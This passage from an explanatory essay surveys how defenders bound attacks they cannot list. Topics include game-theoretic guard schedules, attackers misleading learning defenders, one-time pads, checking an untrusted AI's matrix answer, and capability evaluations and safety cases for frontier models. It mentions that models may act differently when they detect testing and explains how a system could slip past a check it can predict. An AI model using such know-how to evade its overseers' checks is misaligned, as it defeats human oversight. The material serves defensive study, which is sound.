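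With the third table, where players' mistakes did less harm, DOBSS did significantly better than the first versions of COBRA against players who knew the exact probabilities. After seeing these results, Pita and colleagues tried other values of α and found one that reversed the ranking, with COBRA averaging −1.35 against −1.5 for DOBSS. They had no precise rule for choosing either allowance in advance.

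As ε grows, COBRA guards against more of the attacker's choices, and its guaranteed payoff falls or stays the same. Once ε is more than twice the largest payoff, every door counts as near-best and COBRA becomes the maximin strategy. In a zero-sum game, ε makes no difference, because any mistake by the attacker helps the defender.

Both allowances are for attackers who reason worse, or see less, than the standard model assumes. The λ in PROTECT, the Coast Guard's program, is the same kind of allowance. Planning for ε keeps the guarantee against a perfect reasoner, whose best choice is always among the near-best ones. Planning for α is riskier. When players had seen nothing, COBRA assumed they would think the pirates equally likely to be behind any door, and it placed the pirates at the few doors such a person would try. This worked well against people, but a more capable attacker could work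 out which doors were left unguarded. High values of α also did badly against ordinary players once they could see the probabilities.

Attackers in the experiment could enter only through one of eight doors. COBRA's uncertainty set consists of some or all of those doors, so even its most cautious setting covers only listed attacks.

### An attacker who misleads a defender who learns

A smaller uncertainty set allows a less conservative plan, so a defender has good reason to learn what the attacker wants. One way is to try different schedules, record which target the attacker strikes each time, and infer how much the attacker values each target. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, showed that an attacker who knows the defender is learning this way can make the learning useless.

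In their example, one guard protects targets A and B. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either. The attacker gains 3 from A and 1 from B, and nothing from a failed attack. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three-quarters of the time. The attacker then expects to gain 3/4 from either target and, under the usual assumption about ties, strikes A. Now suppose the attacker behaves throughout the learning period as if A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that the two targets are equally attractive to the attacker and splits the guard's time evenly.

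| What the defender believes | Guard's time at A and B | Attacker's average gain | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 3/4 and 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| That A and B are worth the same | 1/2 and 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |

The lie doubles both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss. The even split it produces is also the defender's maximin strategy. Gan and colleagues proved that in games of this type, whatever the attacker really wants, no lie works better than one that leads the defender to play maximin. If the maximin strategy gives every target some protection but none of them full protection, every best lie leads the defender to play it. One such lie is to pretend to want exactly what the defender fears. The defender could have computed the maximin strategy without learning anything about the attacker.

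The defender keeps the maximin guarantee and loses only what it could have gained by knowing the attacker, as is also the case with an AI's public advice.

Gan and colleagues also looked for ways to recover some of that gain. Suppose the defender in the example announces that if it concludes A and B are equally attractive, it will guard A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker who keeps up the pretence must then strike B, which is slightly more exposed, and gains about 1/2 instead of the 3/4 it would gain by being honest. Gan and colleagues developed a fast method for finding the best set of such rules when the defender can list the kinds of attacker it might face, and a rougher method for when it cannot.

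In tests on randomly generated games, ignoring the lies lowered the defender's payoff only slightly when the possible attackers were also random. It lowered the payoff much more when one possible attacker always wanted exactly what the defender feared, because the others could benefit from imitating that attacker. In that case, the best rules often recovered nearly all of what the defender would have received against an honest attacker. No rule can beat the maximin payoff against an attacker who truly wants what the defender fears.

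These results assume that the attacker keeps up the pretence indefinitely. In the example, an attacker who dropped it and struck A while the guard was there half the time would again gain 3/2. Gan and colleagues leave this case out because the defender would notice the change of behaviour. That is a fair simplification for a long series of small attacks, but an attacker who needs only one success has little reason to care whether the defender notices afterwards.

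### Choosing the set

Ben-Tal and colleagues state as a basic assumption of the method that the planner answers for the consequences "when, and only when" the true data lie in U. Robust optimization therefore works well when the defender knows what kinds of events can happen but not how large they will be. For example, the defender may not know whether the port is worth 5 million or 9 million, or whether a storm will push on a bridge harder than any on record. If U describes only the port and the depot, sabotage of the supplier is still an unlisted attack, and the robust plan has no guarantee against it.

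The obvious response is to enlarge the set, U. Engineers do this when they make the bars of a railway bridge 30% to 50% thicker than their calculations require. Ben-Tal and colleagues count the ability to enlarge U as an advantage of robust optimization, since a planner who works with probabilities can make one scenario more likely only by making others less likely. But thicker bars help only against things that bend or break bars, and enlarging the set has a drawback that eventually defeats the purpose.

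Suppose the company with 30 million in assets includes every possible attack in U, even one that destroys all the sites however well they are protected. Every plan that keeps the assets then has a worst-case loss of at least 30 million. A guard who costs 1 million raises that loss to 31 million, so the best plan under this method is to leave the sites unguarded. If the company could sell the assets for 25 million, the best plan would be to sell them and go out of business, since a certain loss of 5 million is better than a possible loss of 30 million. The same problem arises if a defender assigns a bad enough payoff to a virtual move, the placeholder for an attack nobody can describe.

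Studies by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found that robustness worsened the objective value by less than 1% when the numbers the planner already had were subject to errors of a tenth of a percent. That result does not indicate how much robustness would worsen the objective value with sets of this size.

A better way to handle unlisted attacks is to define U by the effects of attacks instead of their methods. The uncertainty set for the cantilever arm, for example, contains every small force on the ten joints, whether it comes from the wind or from something nobody has imagined. The site example also uses effects, with the loss from an unlisted attack set at 10 million per site because that is what a site contains, however it is attacked.

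This works only if all the harm comes through the quantities that U describes. Somebody who saws through a bar of the arm does damage without applying any force in the set. If a site stores dangerous chemicals, or files on a million customers, an attack there can cost far more than the site's contents are worth, so 10 million is the wrong limit. The defender must therefore consider what an attacker could do with the contents of a site, as well as what the company would lose without them.

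The limits on size and number also need a basis that doesn't depend on the attacks people have already seen. The value of the goods in a warehouse is such a limit, as is the balance of an account that can't be overdrawn. The fact that no attack has ever cost a company more than 2 million doesn't justify a limit of 2 million. The budget Γ is usually the hardest number to justify. A company can justify a small Γ if its sites have different locks, separate staff and no common network, because an attacker who got into one site would then have to find a way into the next. If one password opens all the sites, Γ should equal the number of sites.

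## Conservative bounds: guarantees that hold against every attacker

A *conservative bound* is a limit on the attacker's success, or on the damage done, that holds for every attack within stated assumptions. For example, the value of the goods in a warehouse limits the loss from any theft of them. Other bounds need a proof, which can cover attacks nobody has listed by using something all attacks must share. Every code-breaking method, for instance, starts from the intercepted message and ends in a guess about the original. If the two messages are statistically unrelated, no method can do better than guessing without the intercepted message.

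A defender who faces a more capable AI should prefer bounds that hold no matter how much computing power the attacker has. Few such bounds exist, and most practical security depends on weaker guarantees.

### A message that carries no information

Suppose the port-and-depot company tells its guard each evening where to stand the next day, and the attacker reads every message. The company writes 1 for the port and 0 for the depot. The company and the guard had earlier met, tossed a fair coin once for each day to come, and each kept a secret list of the results as ones and zeros, called the key. Every evening the company adds that day's key bit to the message, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and sends the result. The guard adds the same key bit, which cancels it and leaves the original message.

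| Message | Key bit | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Port (1) | 0 | 1 |
| Port (1) | 1 | 0 |
| Depot (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Depot (0) | 1 | 1 |

Both messages produce a 1 half the time. If the attacker already believed that the guard would be at the port with probability 2/3, the probability after seeing a 1 is

(2/3 × 1/2) ÷ (2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

The attacker has learned nothing. The same argument works for a message of n bits. For each possible message, exactly one key turns it into the text the attacker intercepted, and every key has probability 2^(−n). Trying all the keys doesn't help, because they produce every possible message of that length, with no sign of which one the company sent.

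Cryptographers call this scheme the *one-time pad*. Gilbert Vernam developed it, and Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949. Only the key has to be secret. Reyzin explains in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* that cryptographers have assumed since Kerckhoffs in 1883 that the enemy knows everything else about the system.

This guarantee requires a key as long as all the messages combined, and Shannon proved that no other scheme can provide it with a shorter one. If there are fewer keys than possible messages, an attacker who decrypts the intercepted text with every key will find that some messages never appear, and can rule them out. An hour of video at 5 megabits a second would need 2.25 gigabytes of key, delivered secretly beforehand.

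The guarantee fails if the company reuses a key or stretches a short one. If the company uses the same key bit on Monday and Tuesday, the attacker can add the two intercepted bits, which cancels the key and shows whether the guard is moving. Vernam's first cipher repeated its key and was easy to break even when the key was very long, according to Cryptosmith's *One-Time Pads* (2007). Using software to stretch a short key into a long one turns the pad into a stream cipher, which is only as safe as the software.

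The proof also covers only secrecy. An attacker who can alter messages could flip every bit on its way to the guard without knowing what any of them means. The guard would then stand at the port one day in three instead of two days in three, and strikes on the port would cost the company 4 million on average instead of 2 million. If the company anticipates tampering, it can detect such changes, with an equally strong kind of guarantee, by using more secret key on each message.

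### Checking the work of a stronger machine

A weak defender can sometimes rely on an answer from a more capable, untrustworthy system. Rūsiņš Freivalds published the standard example in 1977. It involves multiplying matrices, which here are square tables of numbers. Suppose an AI receives two n-by-n matrices, A and B, and returns a third, C, as their product. The defender wants to check C without doing the whole multiplication.

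The defender waits until the AI has handed over C, then tosses a coin for each of n positions to make a list r of zeros and ones. Next, the defender multiplies r by B and the result by A, separately multiplies r by C, and compares:

A·(B·r) = C·r?

If C is right, the two sides always agree, so any difference shows that C is wrong. They can also agree when C is wrong, and we need to know how often that happens.

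Let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The test can pass only if row i of D, multiplied by r, equals zero. Suppose the defender tosses the coin for position j last. The other tosses have then fixed the rest of the sum, and the last toss either adds D's entry at i, j or leaves it out. These two outcomes give different sums, so at most one can be zero. A wrong C therefore passes a trial with probability at most 1/2.

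For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives the matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the AI changes the 50 to 51. With r = (1, 0), both sides of the comparison equal (19, 43), so the defender misses the error. With r = (1, 1), the two sides are (41, 93) and (41, 94), so the defender knows the answer is false.

Twenty trials with fresh tosses let a false answer through with probability at most 1/2^20, or about one in a million. This bound holds whether the answer comes from a faulty calculator or from a system that carefully planned how to deceive the defender, but it requires the AI to give its answer before the tosses. If the AI knew r would be (1, 0), it could put any numbers it liked in the second column and the check would not detect them.

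Each trial takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, twenty trials take about 6 billion, compared with a trillion for the method taught in schools. Faster methods of multiplying exist, but in November 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof, described in Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), that no method can multiply n-by-n matrices in fewer than about n^(9/4) operations. The bound implies that, for large enough matrices, checking takes fewer operations than any method of multiplying.

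*Interactive proofs* extend the idea to claims that the defender cannot quickly check alone. The defender acts as the verifier and asks a stronger party, the prover, a series of questions that depend on secret coin tosses. Suppose a prover claims that two balls have different colours, but they look identical to a colour-blind guard. The guard puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. The prover can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, with about one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row.

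Adi Shamir proved in 1990, building on work by several others, that every problem in the class PSPACE has an interactive proof that a verifier with modest computing power can check. PSPACE includes chess on boards of any size if long stretches without progress count as draws. In principle, a weak computer could therefore check a stronger one's claim about who wins a position, although it could never work through the lines of play itself. The prover may need enormous computing power to answer the verifier's questions, and the claim must have an exact mathematical meaning, which a claim like "this supplier is honest" lacks.

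### Problems that everybody believes are hard

Most encryption uses short keys, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could break it by trying them all. Cryptographers therefore rely on mathematical problems that seem to take far too long to solve. They link a scheme to such a problem with a *reduction*, a method for turning any successful attack on the scheme into a way of solving the problem. If the problem is hard, then so is every attack on the scheme, including attacks nobody has thought of.

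Michael Rabin gave a clean example in 1979. His method scrambles a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after dividing by N, the product of two secret prime numbers. To unscramble it, an attacker must find a number whose square leaves the same remainder.

Suppose a scheme scrambles a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by N, and somebody builds a machine that unscrambles the results by some unknown method. Take N = 77. A user secretly picks 9 at random, and since 81 leaves a remainder of 4, gives the machine a 4. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 4: 2, 9, 68 and 75. The machine cannot determine which one the user picked. If it returns 2, the user calculates 9 − 2 = 7 and 9 + 2 = 11, which are the secret primes. An answer of 75 also reveals them after one more easy step. Answers of 9 and 68 are useless, but the user can try again with another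 random number, and each try succeeds half the time. Any machine that unscrambles these numbers can therefore be used to find the prime factors of N, so breaking the scheme is at least as hard as factoring.

Nobody has proved that factoring, or any other problem used in such a reduction, is hard. It is still unknown whether P equals NP, meaning that every answer that is easy to check is also easy to find. If it does, keys for most schemes would be easy to find, because a correct key is easy to recognise. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that even a proof that P equals NP might not break any real system, because its effect would depend on how efficiently computers could then solve the problems. For example, a method that takes n^50 steps counts as easy in theory but is useless in practice. A proof that P and NP differ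 would not guarantee security either, because it would show only that some cases of certain problems are hard, and encryption needs typical cases to be hard.

Proofs of hardness have been very hard to find. According to Infobae, OpenAI's matrix paper also contained the first proof that a certain kind of task needs a circuit that grows faster than its input. The task is to check whether all the items on a list are different, and researchers had sought such a proof since the 1970s. Tel Aviv University computer scientist Or Zamir thinks this may have raised the chance that someone will settle P versus NP from 1% to 5%. Cryptographers need much more than slightly faster growth, because the attacker's work has to grow faster than any fixed power of the key length.

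Until such proofs exist, cryptographers trust that a problem is hard because many clever people have failed to solve it. The history of multiplication shows the limits of that evidence. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that about n log n would be enough, and Harvey and van der Hoeven eventually found such a method in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. For numbers with a billion binary digits, that means roughly 30 billion steps instead of a billion billion, ignoring constant factors. Doubling the number of digits slightly more than doubles the work, as Science News' *Mathematicians may have found the fastest way to multiply huge numbers* explains.

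Most experts believed that no method could pass this barrier. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that needs very slightly fewer steps. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, describes it as perhaps the most shocking result in a release of hundreds, because so few people would have predicted that anyone could pass the barrier. The method has no practical use, and no security system depended on the barrier, but experts had agreed on the wrong answer for about half a century. Experts can also expect a faster method than is possible. Many had expected the matrix exponent to be 2, but it is 9/4.

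According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced later that month that an AI model had disproved the *exponential time hypothesis*, an assumption much closer to cryptography. The hypothesis is that for some problems a computer can do little better than try nearly every possible answer, and hundreds of studies rely on it. Russell Impagliazzo, one of its two inventors, expected no immediate consequences for almost anybody. Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted it for years, which suggests that defenders should consider how many specialists doubt an assumption as well as how long it has lasted.

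### Choosing which assumption to trust

HAWK's designers also relied on a problem that turned out to be easier than they thought. In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on the wider family of lattice problems. Two new US standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on these problems being hard. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum attack that beats earlier ones as the lattices grow. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers judged the attack far short of breaking either standard, since at the sizes people use it would take much more computing than older attacks that are themselves impractical.

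The result still weakens a common response to such news, lengthening the key. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the panel found that scaling up the standards in a certain way would increase their security against quantum computers much more slowly than people had believed. The panel also expects others to improve the attack soon.

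Both standards use structured lattices, whose regular patterns make encryption fast. The new attack exploits this kind of lattice. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, which lack these patterns and are less efficient. Defenders can often rely on a safer assumption by giving up speed.

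Defenders can also avoid depending on a single assumption. The panel recommended hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker must break both. It also recommended systems whose owners can quickly replace a broken scheme (Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* gives its advice in full). Replacing a scheme does not protect messages that an attacker has already copied, so a message that must stay secret for thirty years needs an assumption that will hold that long, even against future AI systems. The one-time pad is the exception, because later progress in mathematics cannot affect it.

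In April 2024 the researcher Yilei Chen announced a quantum attack that would have undermined lattice encryption, and experts took eight days to find the error, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. The cryptographer Tal Rabin said at the time that assumptions are in some ways a "social belief system". The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI has become good at code-breaking at a convenient time, while the world is still choosing its new standards. Mathematical problems that survive the scrutiny will deserve more trust. This assumes that defenders see the results, but an attacker with a private model has no reason to publish them.

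### Counting flaws nobody has found

Another kind of bound depends on the structure of the defender's system. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) proposed *k-zero-day safety*, a measure that counts how many different unknown flaws an intruder would have to exploit to reach something valuable. They pessimistically assume that nobody can tell which programs contain such flaws. Any program that accepts network connections might have one, and an intruder who exploits it may gain full control of the machine running the program.

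The fuller version, *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013), begins with a small network of two machines. Machine 1 runs a website and a remote-login program. Machine 2 runs the same login program and holds the valuable data. A firewall lets outsiders reach machine 1 but blocks them from machine 2. None of the software has a known flaw. The owner can leave the login program on machine 1 open to everyone or use a filter that admits only certain addresses.

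| Intruder's route to machine 2 | Unknown flaws needed, login open | Unknown flaws needed, login filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Website on machine 1, then login on machine 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Login on machine 1, then login on machine 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Firewall, then login on machine 2 | 2 | 2 |

The second route takes two steps in the open version but needs only one flaw, because the same flaw works on both machines. With the filter, the intruder must also find a flaw in the filter. Adding the filter therefore raises k, the smallest number in each column, from 1 to 2, and the owner can work this out without describing any flaw. A scanner that looks for known flaws would rate the two arrangements as equally safe.

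The same k can provide much less protection against a more capable intruder. Suppose an intruder must get past three barriers and finds a flaw in each with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 0.1, the intruder gets through all three 0.1% of the time. If it is 0.8, the intruder gets through 51% of the time (0.8³), and the owner would need 31 barriers to reduce that to 0.1%.

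Independence is also doubtful when the owner doesn't know how capable the attacker is. Suppose there are three barriers, and the attacker is equally likely to be a weak one with a 0.1 chance at each barrier or a strong one with a 0.8 chance. Cubing the average chance of 0.45 gives a 9% risk, but the true risk is the average of 0.1% and 51%, or about 26%. An AI that is good at finding flaws in one program will probably be good at finding them in the next, so an attacker that gets through the first barrier is more likely to get through the others. Wang and colleagues note that risk falls exponentially with k only if the flaws are independent, and they use k to rank networks without claiming a probability.

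Finding k is also hard. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues write in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that computing its exact value is intractable, and that the method needs a complete map of how an intruder could move through the network. The map must include every connection, though it doesn't have to list flaws. If it left out a modem on machine 2, the true k would be 1 but the calculation would still give 2.

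### Caps on damage

A defender may be able to limit the damage a successful attack can do without making the attack less likely to succeed. If an AI agent pays a company's bills from an account that holds 10,000 dollars and cannot be overdrawn, no trick can make the agent spend more than 10,000 dollars of the company's money. The cap also makes the agent less useful, because the agent can't pay a bill for 50,000 dollars.

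Capping the loss from each attack is valuable because the defender doesn't need to estimate how likely an unlisted attack is. The company in the earlier example had reserves of 12 million and went bankrupt after three of its ten unlisted attacks. If it had capped the loss from each attack at 1 million, all ten would have cost at most 10 million, and it would have survived to learn from each one. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio makes the same point about networks in MeriTalk's report, saying that dividing a network into separate parts determines whether a break-in is "an incident or a catastrophe".

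Some caps limit the rate of damage, so the total is at most that rate multiplied by the time until somebody stops the attack. An account that releases at most 1,000 dollars a day loses at most 5,000 dollars if the owner always notices and stops the theft within five days. The attacker has a reason to avoid notice, and the assumption that the owner will notice in time needs its own evidence.

Limits on materials can also provide such a bound. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. Any bomb design needs material, so a laboratory with 2 kilograms is a much smaller danger than one with 20. But caps at separate places add up, so a thief who robs four laboratories with 2 kilograms each has 8 kilograms.

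Information is harder to protect with a cap, because a limit on quantity protects only things whose value is proportional to their size. Suppose a company's records on a million customers fill a gigabyte, and its network lets out at most a megabyte a day. Copying all the records would take about a thousand days, however clever the thief, but the password to the company's bank account is only a few bytes long and could get out in the first second.

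A limit on money has a similar weakness. The agent's account holds 10,000 dollars, so the company can lose no more than that from the account, but an attacker could use the money to pay someone to burn down the depot.

### Proofs about AI systems

Some researchers hope to establish guarantees of this kind for AI systems. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a three-part approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the outside world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

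A proof covers every situation in the model, including those no tester would have thought to try. The system that writes the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a simple program can check each step, much as Freivalds' method checks a product. Pérez-Acle's theorem, that no checker can approve every harmless program, doesn't rule this out, because developers need only one system that comes with a proof and can reject all the others.

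Take a driverless vehicle at the port that travels at up to 10 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second in each second. From full speed it stops in

10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres.

If a simple controller always brakes when an obstacle is within 12 metres, the vehicle will never hit anything that stands still. This holds whatever route the AI chooses and whatever its goals are, as long as it cannot override the controller.

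In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson replied to the general proposal by arguing that a proof is about a model, not about the world. If somebody has spilled oil on the dock and the vehicle can slow by only 4 metres per second each second, it needs 12.5 metres to stop and hits the obstacle, even though the proof contains no mistake. Dickson argues that for the most serious threats from AI, the relevant parts of the world are too complicated to model and measure as accurately as a strong guarantee would need. Calculating a vehicle's stopping distance takes one line of algebra, but a proof that a new strand of DNA cannot start an epidemic would need a model of the human body and of how people mix.

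Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argued in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach doesn't need a complete model of the world, only one that is good enough for a particular use. The port could assume that the vehicle slows by only 3 metres per second each second, which is cautious enough to cover the oil. The vehicle must then start to brake nearly 17 metres from any obstacle. On an open quay this is a small inconvenience, but on a crowded dock the vehicle might never move. A designer can therefore sometimes prove a system safe despite uncertainty about the world, but the cautious assumptions limit what the system can do.

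Later results have answered another of Dickson's doubts, that AI would not help much with verification until it was too late. The effort needed to write and check difficult proofs is falling quickly. OpenAI's release of October 2026 contained 722 mathematical papers, and thezvi reports that its model spent an average of about three hours of computing on each solution. OpenAI later withdrew three of the papers, none of which had a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

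None of this narrows the gap between model and world. The October theorems avoid that gap because they are about numbers, graphs and equations, which their definitions specify completely. Knodel makes a related point about cryptography, where a computer-checked theorem may not have the security consequences people think it has. Proof-based safety looks most promising for software, because a program's instructions almost completely describe what it will do. It is least promising where harm depends on how human bodies respond or what people decide, as in many of the worst fears about AI.

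### Broken assumptions and forgotten channels

A proof replaces a list of attacks with a list of assumptions, which is usually much shorter and which experts can examine item by item. An assumption can still be false, and the defender may lose more at once when it is. If somebody found a fast way to factor large numbers, every system that relies on factoring being hard would become unsafe at once.

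A bound can also fail while all its stated assumptions are true, because harm arrives through a channel that the model leaves out. Rabin's scheme has a famous weakness of this sort when its owner, who knows the secret primes, agrees to unscramble numbers that other people send in. An attacker picks 9, sends in 4 and may get back 2. If so, the attacker can work out the primes, because the owner has done what the machine does in the reduction. The same argument that proves the scheme safe against attackers who only see scrambled numbers therefore gives a way to break it when they can have numbers unscrambled.

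Something similar happened with seL4, a small operating-system core whose designers gave a computer-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. The proof assumes that the processor works as documented, and it doesn't cover how long operations take. In January 2018 researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, attacks in which one program reads another's secrets by timing the processor's access to memory. The attacks used a physical effect found in nearly all modern processors. The theorems about seL4 had left this effect out, so the attacks didn't contradict them.

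These cases support a remark in Infosecurity Magazine's report that attackers very rarely target the cryptography itself, and instead target how it is built into a product. Yudkowsky's argument about the air conditioner also applies here. A defender can list every channel that current physics suggests, but an attacker who knows more physics, or has worked out more of its consequences, may find another.

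Backing up one bound with another gives some protection, especially when the two rely on different assumptions. The vehicle's braking rule depends on a sensor, which an attacker might blind. A mechanical limiter that holds the vehicle to 3 metres per second would still work. Because collision energy is proportional to the square of the speed, the limiter would reduce that energy to 9% of its full-speed value. However, journeys otherwise made at full speed would take more than three times as long.

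## Capability-limited evaluation: testing against attackers of known strength

Even without a bound that covers every attacker, a defender can find out which attackers a defence withstands. A *capability-limited evaluation* supports a claim of safety only against attackers up to a stated level of ability. Buyers of safes rely on such claims. A safe with the American rating TL-30 has held out for 30 minutes of working time against expert testers with ordinary hand and power tools, but the rating doesn't cover attacks with a cutting torch.

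For a defence against AI systems, or against people who use them, the argument goes like this:

1. Measure how able the possible attackers are.
2. Test the defence with people or AI models that are at least as able.
3. Leave a margin, by using testers well above the measured level.
4. Claim safety only against attackers up to the testers' level, and only until the date when attackers are likely to reach it.

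Nobody has to list the attacks, because the testers think of their own.

### Arguing that a system is not able to do harm

If the possible attacker is an AI system that its developer can examine, measuring its capabilities may be enough to show that it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this claim an *inability argument*. A developer can present it in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

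Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published an early template for hacking risks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Several of them worked at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The template starts with the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into narrower claims until a test can settle each one.

In their main example, someone with no technical training uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer tests this with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player searches a practice system for a hidden string of characters, rather than on a real power station. Ideally, real novices and apprentices first try the exercises without AI, so the developer knows what score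 to expect at each skill level. If a novice using the AI still scores below the apprentice level, the developer has evidence of inability.

Goemans and colleagues propose that developers test at least the easiest ways of doing harm. They argue that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. This saves a great deal of testing, but it assumes that the tasks people find easy are also easy for AI systems. The program that beats KataGo at Go loses to amateurs, so a test of basic Go skill would have wrongly suggested that it couldn't beat KataGo. Similarly, a hacking system could fail a beginner's exercises but succeed at a task that experts find hard.

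The template covers unlisted attacks by definition, because it classes every cyberattack as either conventional, meaning it resembles known attacks, or novel, meaning it doesn't. The developer tests only for conventional attacks. For novel ones, the developer monitors the system and the wider world after release, revises the safety case if something new turns up, and keeps a plan for taking the system offline quickly. The category "novel attacks" is in effect a virtual move, which completes the list without describing the attacks missing from it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could occur faster than anyone can respond, and that developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Developers also can't withdraw a model they have published for anyone to download.

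### When developers can no longer claim inability

In 2025 OpenAI still relied largely on its models' limitations for confidence that they were safe to release, according to its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*. The policy predicted that this would soon change. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the "critical" threshold.

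An inability argument requires the developer to rule out the ability in question, so it fails once the tests become inconclusive. That may happen well before the model is dangerous, because failing to rule out an ability is weaker than showing that the model has it.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that early versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Over two years of using the policy, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to tell when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, according to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. Anthropic (2026) announced a substantially rewritten version in February. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible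 Scaling Policy* (2026), is built around published risk reports and includes procedures for outsiders to review them.

A developer who can't show that a model lacks an ability has to show that safeguards would stop the model or its users from using that ability. The tests must then include attacks on the safeguards, and who has to carry out those attacks depends on the measured strength of the attacker.

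### Measuring the attacker

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses an AI agent's ability as a *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as how long a human expert would need for a task that METR expects the agent to complete with 50% probability. METR gives each agent over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The agent tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time people took.

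Better prompts, a web browser, software for organising long tasks, or extra training on relevant examples can dramatically improve an agent's performance, and people keep finding such improvements after a model's release. Goemans and colleagues therefore want testers to keep trying until further effort brings little gain. Even then, testers may get less out of a model than a hostile government that can train it on a private collection of software flaws. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which OpenAI's framework treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do. Models may also behave differently when they can tell someone is testing them.

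So measurement, like an incomplete list of attacks, tends to make the defender look safer than they are. The developer's interests can increase this bias. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks at which the system does badly. Outsiders could correct for this, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that their access depends on company policy. When four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company redacted the most important evidence from their published report.

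*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks measure the hardest things a model can do and hide the easy things it sometimes gets wrong. Its 544 questions are ones most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Given four chances, they got every group of related questions right at least once. When they had to be right consistently, on repeated tries and on close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Across the 18 models tested, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

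Whether the ceiling or the floor matters for an attacker depends on what a mistake costs. Take an attacker who succeeds on 5% of tries and can try again without anyone noticing. The chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k,

which is 64% after 20 tries and over 99% after 100. This attacker needs only a high ceiling. Now take an intruder who must perform 20 actions in a row without setting off an alarm, and who slips on 5% of them. That intruder gets through 0.95^20 of the time, or 36%, and would gain a lot from a higher floor.

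Real attempts are seldom independent, which limits what an attacker gains by retrying. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore have raised its success rate from about a half to about two-thirds at most. But an attacker with many possible targets can choose the ones where it always succeeds.

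Before claiming that an attacker can't do something, a defender should measure the attacker's best performance, allowing many tries and the best available tools. A model that makes mistakes on simple everyday problems may still be capable of a serious attack. Worst-case performance matters more for the defender's own systems, since an AI system that screens every payment has to judge all of them correctly.

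### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose the port-and-depot company lets an AI system pay its bills and hires testers to trick the system into paying a false one. They try 300 times and never succeed. If the true chance of success on each try is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when

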